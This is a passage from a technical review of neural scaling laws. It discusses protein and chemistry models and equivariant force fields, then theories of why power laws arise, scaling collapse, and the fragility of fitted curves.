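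The account is persuasive but incomplete, because a confident model can still predict mutations well. ESM-2's largest version averaged 0.47 on proteins where its probabilities closely followed EVE's and 0.23 where they did not. Hou and colleagues conclude that a model predicts mutations well when it has captured the evolutionary pattern among a protein's relatives. But EVE itself predicts mutations well, so a model that agrees with it should too. The result does not explain why a large model captures the pattern for some proteins and not others. Chance plays some part, since among five models that differed only in their random seed, the average log-probability differed by more than 0.5 nats for about 10 percent of proteins.

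Another explanation is that a model can lower its loss by learning similarities between proteins that may not matter for function. Related species have similar proteins partly because they share ancestors, and Rogozhnikov thinks large models almost certainly learn these family resemblances. The results for ProSST, a model that also receives the protein's structure, are consistent with this explanation. Its perplexity kept improving with size, but it predicted protein properties best at about 110 million parameters.

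Training on more sequences has not produced a clear scaling law either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. Performance on ProteinGym improved, but not steadily. The paper infers that the field has not reached data saturation, but the irregular trend could equally mean that the additional sequences contain little new information about function.

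*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) tested how well each layer of the models predicts mutations. In ESM-2 versions with 650 million parameters or more, the middle layers performed strongly and later ones added little. The same was true of the larger models in ProGen2, the predecessor of ProGen3, while ProGen3 improved more steadily from layer to layer. Some of the extra depth in large models therefore adds little to mutation prediction.

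### Structure and design still benefit

A protein's shape depends on which amino acids end up next to one another, and larger models are often better at supplying this information. *Integration of pre-trained protein language models into geometric deep learning networks* fed the outputs of ESM-2 models into networks that work on three-dimensional protein structures. Results improved as the ESM-2 model grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The benefit may level off at larger sizes. In Cheng's test of predicting which amino acids touch, a model with 470 million parameters scored 0.78, while models with 3 billion and 10.7 billion parameters both scored 0.91.

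The best evidence on how scale affects the design of new proteins comes from Profluent's laboratory tests. Larger ProGen3 models generated proteins from families that smaller ones never produced. The model with 46 billion parameters generated 59 percent more sequences that differed substantially from one another than the one with 3 billion, and 198 percent more than the one with 339 million. Cells typically made the generated proteins in amounts comparable to natural ones, whichever model had designed them. Scale therefore increased the range of usable designs more than the quality of each one.

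Profluent also used laboratory measurements to adjust the models towards desired properties. This raised the largest model's correlation with measured fitness from 0.331 to 0.673, and larger models improved most. According to Rogozhnikov, performance often peaked at about 3 billion parameters before the adjustment, but usually kept rising with size afterwards. Large models may therefore contain useful information about function that their raw probabilities do not reflect.

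However, fine-tuning does not always favour large models. *Boosting In-Silicon Directed Evolution with Fine-Tuned Protein Language Model and Tree Search* (2025) used ESM-2 to guide a search for improved proteins. Without fine-tuning, results tended to improve with size on most tasks, up to 15 billion parameters. But a 35-million-parameter model, fine-tuned on relatives of the target protein, beat the largest one on most tasks, and size made little difference among fine-tuned models. The fine-tuning used related sequences rather than laboratory measurements, which may be why the result differs from Profluent's.

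### Molecules and the forces between atoms

Chemists can write a small molecule as a string of symbols, which a language model can learn to continue. *Neural scaling of deep chemical models* (Frey, Soklaski, Axelrod and colleagues, 2023) covers both these models and networks that predict the forces between atoms. The chemical language models ranged from about 78,000 to 1.2 billion parameters and trained for 10 epochs, according to Heidenreich's notes on the paper. Their scaling exponent was 0.17 on the largest dataset. For force-predicting networks with built-in rotational symmetry, the exponent was 0.26. At these exponents, halving the error takes about a 59-fold increase in scale for the language models and a 14-fold increase for the force-predicting networks.

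Force prediction is a useful test because researchers can calculate the correct answers from quantum mechanics. The calculation gives the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, but it takes a lot of compute, so chemists train networks to approximate it. If a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate in exactly the same way. A network can learn this rule from examples, or its designers can build it in, which makes the network equivariant.

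*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* compared four designs on 34 million molecular configurations, counting each atom as a token. The table's last two columns are calculated from the fitted exponents.

| Network | Treatment of symmetry | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the loss | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | none built in | 0.14 | 132× | 0.53 |
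| EGNN | simple vectors | 0.17 | 55× | 0.50 |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 15× | 0.49 |
| eSEN | more detailed geometric features | 0.40 | 6× | 0.48 |

All four designs should divide compute almost equally between model size and data, as language models do, but they improve at very different rates as compute grows. Design changes the slope of the curve here, so the advantage of a better design grows with compute, whereas Baidu's researchers had found that changing a network's design shifted the curve without changing its slope. Using more detailed geometric features within eSEN also raised its exponent, which makes it less likely that some unrelated difference between the networks caused the pattern.

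The compute fits assume an irreducible loss of zero, and the separate fits for model size and data give values close to zero. This is plausible because the positions and types of the atoms determine the answer, whereas many different amino acids could come next in a protein.

The researchers, Khang Ngo and Siamak Ravanbakhsh, also tried teaching the symmetry to the MPNN. Adding a penalty for violating it left the compute exponent unchanged. Training on randomly rotated molecules helped when data was scarce. With 1 percent of the dataset repeated 100 times, the rotations kept the power law from breaking down, and the exponent was 0.14, the same as with fresh data. The rotations therefore prevented overfitting but did not make the MPNN improve as fast as the equivariant networks.

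This challenges Sutton's view that building in human knowledge eventually holds a method back, though the experiments were small. Each model had to fit on a single GPU, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did not use the laws to forecast a larger run. They also left out ordinary transformers, which have scaled best in most other domains but became unstable here as they grew. One earlier study they cite found that networks without built-in symmetry could match equivariant ones when given rotated data and enough compute.

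## Why power laws recur, and doubts about the fits

A network's error often falls roughly as a power of its size or the amount of training data, in domains as different as photographs, board games and the forces between atoms. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the causes as "poorly understood" and lists at least three rival explanations. Some explanations are based on the geometry of the data and others on the skills a model has to learn, and they make different predictions.

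### Dividing up the data

Photographs of a clock with one hand may have thousands of pixels each, but if only the hand moves, a single number is enough to tell them apart. The photographs lie along a curve in the space of all possible pixel values, so their intrinsic dimension is one. Most data varies in more ways than this, but in far fewer than its raw size suggests. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, propose that a network maps its inputs to a surface of some dimension d. It then uses its parameters to divide this surface into small cells and makes a simple prediction in each. The exponent follows in four steps:

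1. Covering the surface with cells of width s takes about s^(−d) cells, so a network with N parameters has cells about N^(−1/d) wide.
2. Networks built from ReLUs, a standard kind of unit, make a linear prediction within each cell. The error of a linear approximation to a smooth curve grows as s².
3. The loss grows as the square of that error, or s⁴. This holds for squared error and for the reducible part of cross-entropy.
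4. The loss is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d), which gives an exponent of 4/d.

This would also explain why power laws hold over such wide ranges. If d is 17, halving the width of the cells takes 2^17, or about 130,000, times as many parameters. Performance should change smoothly over one halving, so the law should hold across many orders of magnitude, until the model runs out of data or reaches the limit set by noise in the data.

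The table applies the formula to the model-size exponents that Henighan and colleagues fitted.

| Data | Exponent for model size | Implied dimension, 4/α |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 | 0.24 | 17 |
| Images, 16×16 | 0.22 | 18 |
| Images, 32×32 | 0.13 | 31 |
| Images, 64×64, as 256 codes | 0.13 | 31 |
| Video, with frames encoded the same way | 0.24 | 17 |
| Mathematics, harder problems | 0.16 | 25 |
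| Language | 0.07 | 57 |

The dimension rises with resolution, as expected. It is lower for video than for still images with the same encoding, which makes sense only if most of each frame can be predicted from earlier ones.

However, an implied dimension is only as reliable as the exponent used to calculate it. The language fit has no constant for irreducible loss, which lowers its exponent. Hoffmann's formula includes that constant and has a model-size exponent of about 0.34, which would put the dimension of language near 12 instead of 57. *Chimera*'s exponent of 0.315 for 256×256 images gives a dimension of about 13, less than half the value for Henighan's much smaller images.

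### Comparing with measured dimensions

To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan had to measure d without using the exponent. They fed data through a trained network, treated the activity of its last hidden layer as points in space, and compared each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points, but in ten dimensions this is true for only one point in 1,024.

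On artificial data, where networks learned to imitate randomly generated functions of 2 to 19 inputs, the measured dimension was almost exactly 4/α. When the function was a sum of two independent parts, with three and six inputs, the exponent depended on the six inputs of the larger part, not the total of nine, as the theory predicts. Small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, also matched the theory well. On three other image datasets, the power laws themselves were less clear.

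For a GPT-2 language model, the exponent α implied a dimension d of 53, but the measured dimension was above 90. The theory allows this because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, and data with a simple structure can be learned faster. That also makes the theory hard to refute, since any measured dimension above 4/α is consistent with it. The measuring method is fairly accurate only up to about 20 dimensions, so it could not reliably confirm the value of 31 for larger images either.

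Sharma and Kaplan's theory has more trouble explaining the networks that predict forces between atoms. It says a better design should have a larger exponent only if it finds a lower-dimensional surface. The best of those networks had nearly three times the compute exponent of the one without built-in symmetry, so its surface would need about a third as many dimensions. Ignoring rotation removes only three dimensions, which is probably not enough.

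### Universal and data-dependent exponents

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to the amount of data, D. The distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the exponent for data should also be about 4/d. They call this resolution-limited scaling. It occurs when either data or model size alone limits performance, and its exponent depends on the data.

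Scaling is variance-limited when one resource stays fixed and the other becomes very large. For example, a small network trained on increasing amounts of data approaches the best loss that a network of its size can reach. The remaining gap comes from chance differences between the training sample and the population. Their variance shrinks as 1/D, where D is the dataset size, so the exponent should be 1 for any kind of data. A similar argument gives an exponent of 1 for the width of a very wide network trained on a fixed dataset.

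To test both universal exponents, Bahri and colleagues trained networks with about a thousand parameters on much larger datasets, and very wide networks on about a hundred examples. The measured exponents were close to the predicted value of 1 across several datasets, network designs and loss functions.

They also found that resolution-limited exponents depend more on the inputs than on the labels. Merging the 100 classes of an image dataset into broader categories left the exponent for data unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it greatly. The link between exponent and measured dimension was again close for artificial functions and unclear for standard image datasets.

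*Foundational Challenges* considers variance-limited scaling less relevant while developers keep increasing both data and model size. It may matter more in robotics, where a team that trains wider and wider networks on the same demonstrations should soon approach a floor set by the data. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) shows that the two kinds of scaling occur together in linear models. The exponent for the scarcer resource depends on the data, while the exponent for the more plentiful one is 1. A curve can therefore change slope just because a different resource has become the bottleneck.

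*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) applies this theory to a family of chemistry models called MIST. The exponent was about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data, so the paper concludes that data is the bottleneck and that the data's dimension is at least 7.4. But in a deep network, the universal exponent of 1 applies to width, and the number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width, so the expected exponent for parameters is about 0.5. A value of 1 fits only if the network behaves like a linear model, as the paper suggests.

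### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive a power law from skills instead of geometry. They suppose that a model learns discrete skills, called quanta, such as continuing a numbered list, and that it either has a given skill or lacks it. They also assume that the k-th most common skill matters in a share of examples proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and that the model learns the most common skills first. After it has learned n skills, the examples that need a missing skill make up a share proportional to n^(−α), so the reducible loss is a power law in n.

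If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the exponent for model size is α. Loss falls more slowly with data because each new skill is rarer than the last. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples, n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the amount of data, and the exponent for data is α/(α+1). On this account, a smooth loss curve is an average over many sudden improvements.

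Michaud and colleagues showed that this can happen. They built a dataset of 500 small logic tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each task suddenly, and the average loss fell smoothly. However, the exponent for training steps was 0.45, while the theory predicted 0.29.

The evidence from language models is weaker. A few tokens became easy to predict at one model size, but most improved gradually over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the gradual ones depend on many skills at once, though they acknowledge that learning itself may be gradual. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by the skill a small model seemed to use for each. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of 1.24, compared with the expected 1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) has since extended the theory to predict how model size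 and the amount of unique text jointly limit the number of skills, again only for language.

The theory treats skills as independent, so it fits games less well. In Minecraft, a player must collect wood before making a pickaxe, and in Craftax one skill can displace another, so Zheng's group doubts that every environment must have scaling laws. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several newer accounts in which skills depend on one another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes one of these, a "domino" model, partly because the original theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

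The geometric and skills accounts also imply different ways to divide compute, C, between model size and data. The geometric account gives model size and data equal exponents, so the best model size grows as C^0.5. In the skills account it grows as C^(1/(2+α)), which is always slower than C^0.5 and is about C^0.43 if α is 0.34. Hoffmann's original parametric fit for text gave an exponent of 0.46, roughly midway between the two predictions, but the corrected fit gave 0.51. ABRA and *Chimera* gave 0.48 to 0.52 for images, and *Chimera* gave 0.54 to 0.56 for video.

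These results slightly favour the geometric account. But Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier studies and found them too messy to decide between the two accounts. Neither account readily explains why masked protein models gave an exponent of 0.78, or why changing the tokenizer raised the exponent for the same books from 0.44 to 0.66.

### Scaling collapse

The theories so far concern the loss at the end of training. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a regularity in the whole course of training. They rescaled each model's loss curve as

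ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L∞) / (L(1) − L∞)

where x is the fraction of training completed, L(x) is the loss at that point and L∞ is the irreducible loss. Every rescaled curve ends at 1. When each model trained for its compute-optimal length, the curves for different sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another. This is scaling collapse.

Hoffmann's formula explains why. At the compute-optimal split, the penalty for finite data is always α/β times the penalty for finite model size. Writing r for that ratio, the rescaled curve is

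ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−β) + 1) / (r + 1)

Model size cancels out. Qiu and colleagues also prove that collapse occurs only if the best loss at each compute budget, minus L∞, follows a power law. Collapse is therefore evidence for a power law over the range tested, but it does not explain where the power law comes from.

The experiments trained transformers with 10 to 80 million parameters on small generated images and on records of chess games, and simpler networks on an artificial task. When the learning rate fell to zero during training, the curves for different model sizes differed less than repeated runs of one model did. Poorly chosen settings broke this collapse. In the chess experiment, the best amount of data grew as model size to the power 1.02. Raising that power to 1.2 separated the curves but made the final losses only slightly worse. Checking for collapse can therefore reveal badly scaled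 settings that are hard to detect from the final loss.

In 2026, Chickering and colleagues reported the first such test on diffusion models. They rescaled the curves of all six ABRA image generators but repeated the training, with four random seeds each, only for the models with 60, 120 and 250 million parameters. After the first 15 percent of training, the differences between these three sizes were no larger than the differences between seeds.

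This extends collapse to a different kind of loss, but only over a fourfold range of sizes. Diffusion losses are also so noisy that the curves can probably stay within the noise more easily than in Qiu's experiments. Chickering and colleagues left the 60-million-parameter model out of their main fit as a clear outlier. Since collapse requires a power law, either that model was less of an outlier than they thought or the noise hid its deviation.

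### A flexible formula and few points

A power law with a free constant, the irreducible loss, can fit almost any short, flattening curve. Suppose the loss is 3.00, 2.80 and 2.70 at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. The formula fits all three points exactly with an exponent of 0.30 and an irreducible loss of 2.60. If the last measurement were 2.68, the exponent would be 0.22 and the irreducible loss 2.50. If it were 2.72, they would be 0.40 and 2.67. An error of less than 1 percent in one measurement can therefore change the exponent by a quarter to a third.

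More data points help, but the result still depends on how researchers fit the curve. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling, mostly about language. Of these, 45 fitted a law, 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 supplied their analysis code. Among papers that reported the number of points per fit, it ranged from 4 to several hundred and was usually below 50. The survey found that most papers did not report meaningfully validating their law. This may be slightly harsh, since its table lists validation as unspecified for Jones's study of Hex, even though that study forecast the results on larger boards.

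Li and colleagues then refitted three sets of language-model runs, changing one choice at a time:

- Leaving out models above about 100 million parameters greatly changed the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters.
- Using only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a best ratio below 18 at large budgets. Using only runs with at least 22 gave one above 22.
- Training every model at one learning rate, instead of tuning it for each, gave very different laws depending on the rate.
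- The starting values given to the fitting program also mattered. On their own runs, the most thorough search, from 4,500 starting points, often gave the law furthest from Hoffmann's.

A study can therefore find an optimum near whatever ratios it tested. Fits in robotics are probably even more fragile, since some have only three to six data points.

Researchers also discard some data before fitting. Henighan's group dropped its smallest models, and the groups led by Hoffmann and Hilton excluded early checkpoints. This is reasonable because very small models and very short runs behave differently, but it also removes some of the points most likely to show a bend in the curve.

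### Curves that bend

A power law with a constant can flatten as scale increases, but it cannot become steeper or turn upwards. Many real curves do. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that they often start out flat, near the model's initial performance, and only later begin to fall. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) joins several power laws smoothly together. With one break, the formula is

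L(x) = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/x₁)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The exponent is c₀ well below the break at x₁ and c₀ + c₁ well above it, and f sets how gradual the change is. If c₁ is negative enough, the error rises after the break. With more breaks, the formula can describe double descent, in which the error falls, rises and falls again. The paper tests the formula on vision, video, diffusion models, robotics, molecules, reinforcement learning and many other areas, and reports considerably more accurate extrapolations than other formulas gave.

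Caballero and colleagues extended this approach in their unified law, which lets model size, data, training steps and training settings vary together. Every graph in the paper includes points left out of the fit, and one example extrapolates several of these quantities at once to ten times the scale.

This flexibility requires more constants. The plain law has three, a broken law has six with one break and nine with two, and the unified law has even more. A broken law also cannot predict a break beyond the largest run unless the smaller runs already show signs of it. The bend in Meta's robot world models, for instance, was hard to distinguish from a plain power law until close to the largest models.

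Bends in scaling curves are consistent with the geometric theory. Sharma and Kaplan expected power laws to end where noise or a shortage of data dominates, and a change of bottleneck can alter the slope earlier. But bends make it risky to extend a straight line far beyond the measured range.

### Failures that go unpublished

A team that trains three model sizes and sees no improvement has little reason to write a paper about scaling, and may assume that its training settings were wrong. If many teams do this, the published record overstates how reliably scale helps. Sartor and Thompson raised this concern about robotics, though it applies to every domain. Nobody can measure the bias from published papers alone, and surveys of those papers, such as *(Mis)Fitting*, share it.

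Some failures of scaling have been published. Outside researchers were able to test the ESM-2 protein models because they are public, and found that the largest ones predict the effects of mutations worse than medium-sized ones. OpenAI reported that larger Minecraft models played worse before fine-tuning, but the paper's main result was a success. A failure in a private model, with no such success to report, would be much less likely to become public.

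### What held-out predictions can answer

Held-out predictions are a good answer to the objection that the formula fits anything, because researchers fix its constants before they see the result of the larger run. The forecast by Yin's group for video was accurate at about 100 times the compute used in the fit, and the one by Liang's group for images was accurate at about 250 times. The image forecast was nontrivial, since assuming no further improvement would have overestimated the loss by about 16 percent.

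An accurate forecast does not prove that the formula is correct. Liang's formula gave an accurate forecast even though it has no constant for irreducible loss. Most held-out runs also test only the predicted loss, not the recommended split between model size and data, where *(Mis)Fitting* found the most disagreement.

Many of the laws outside language, including ABRA's, have no such test. Teams can publish forecasts selectively too, although some, such as Besnier's, have reported their misses.
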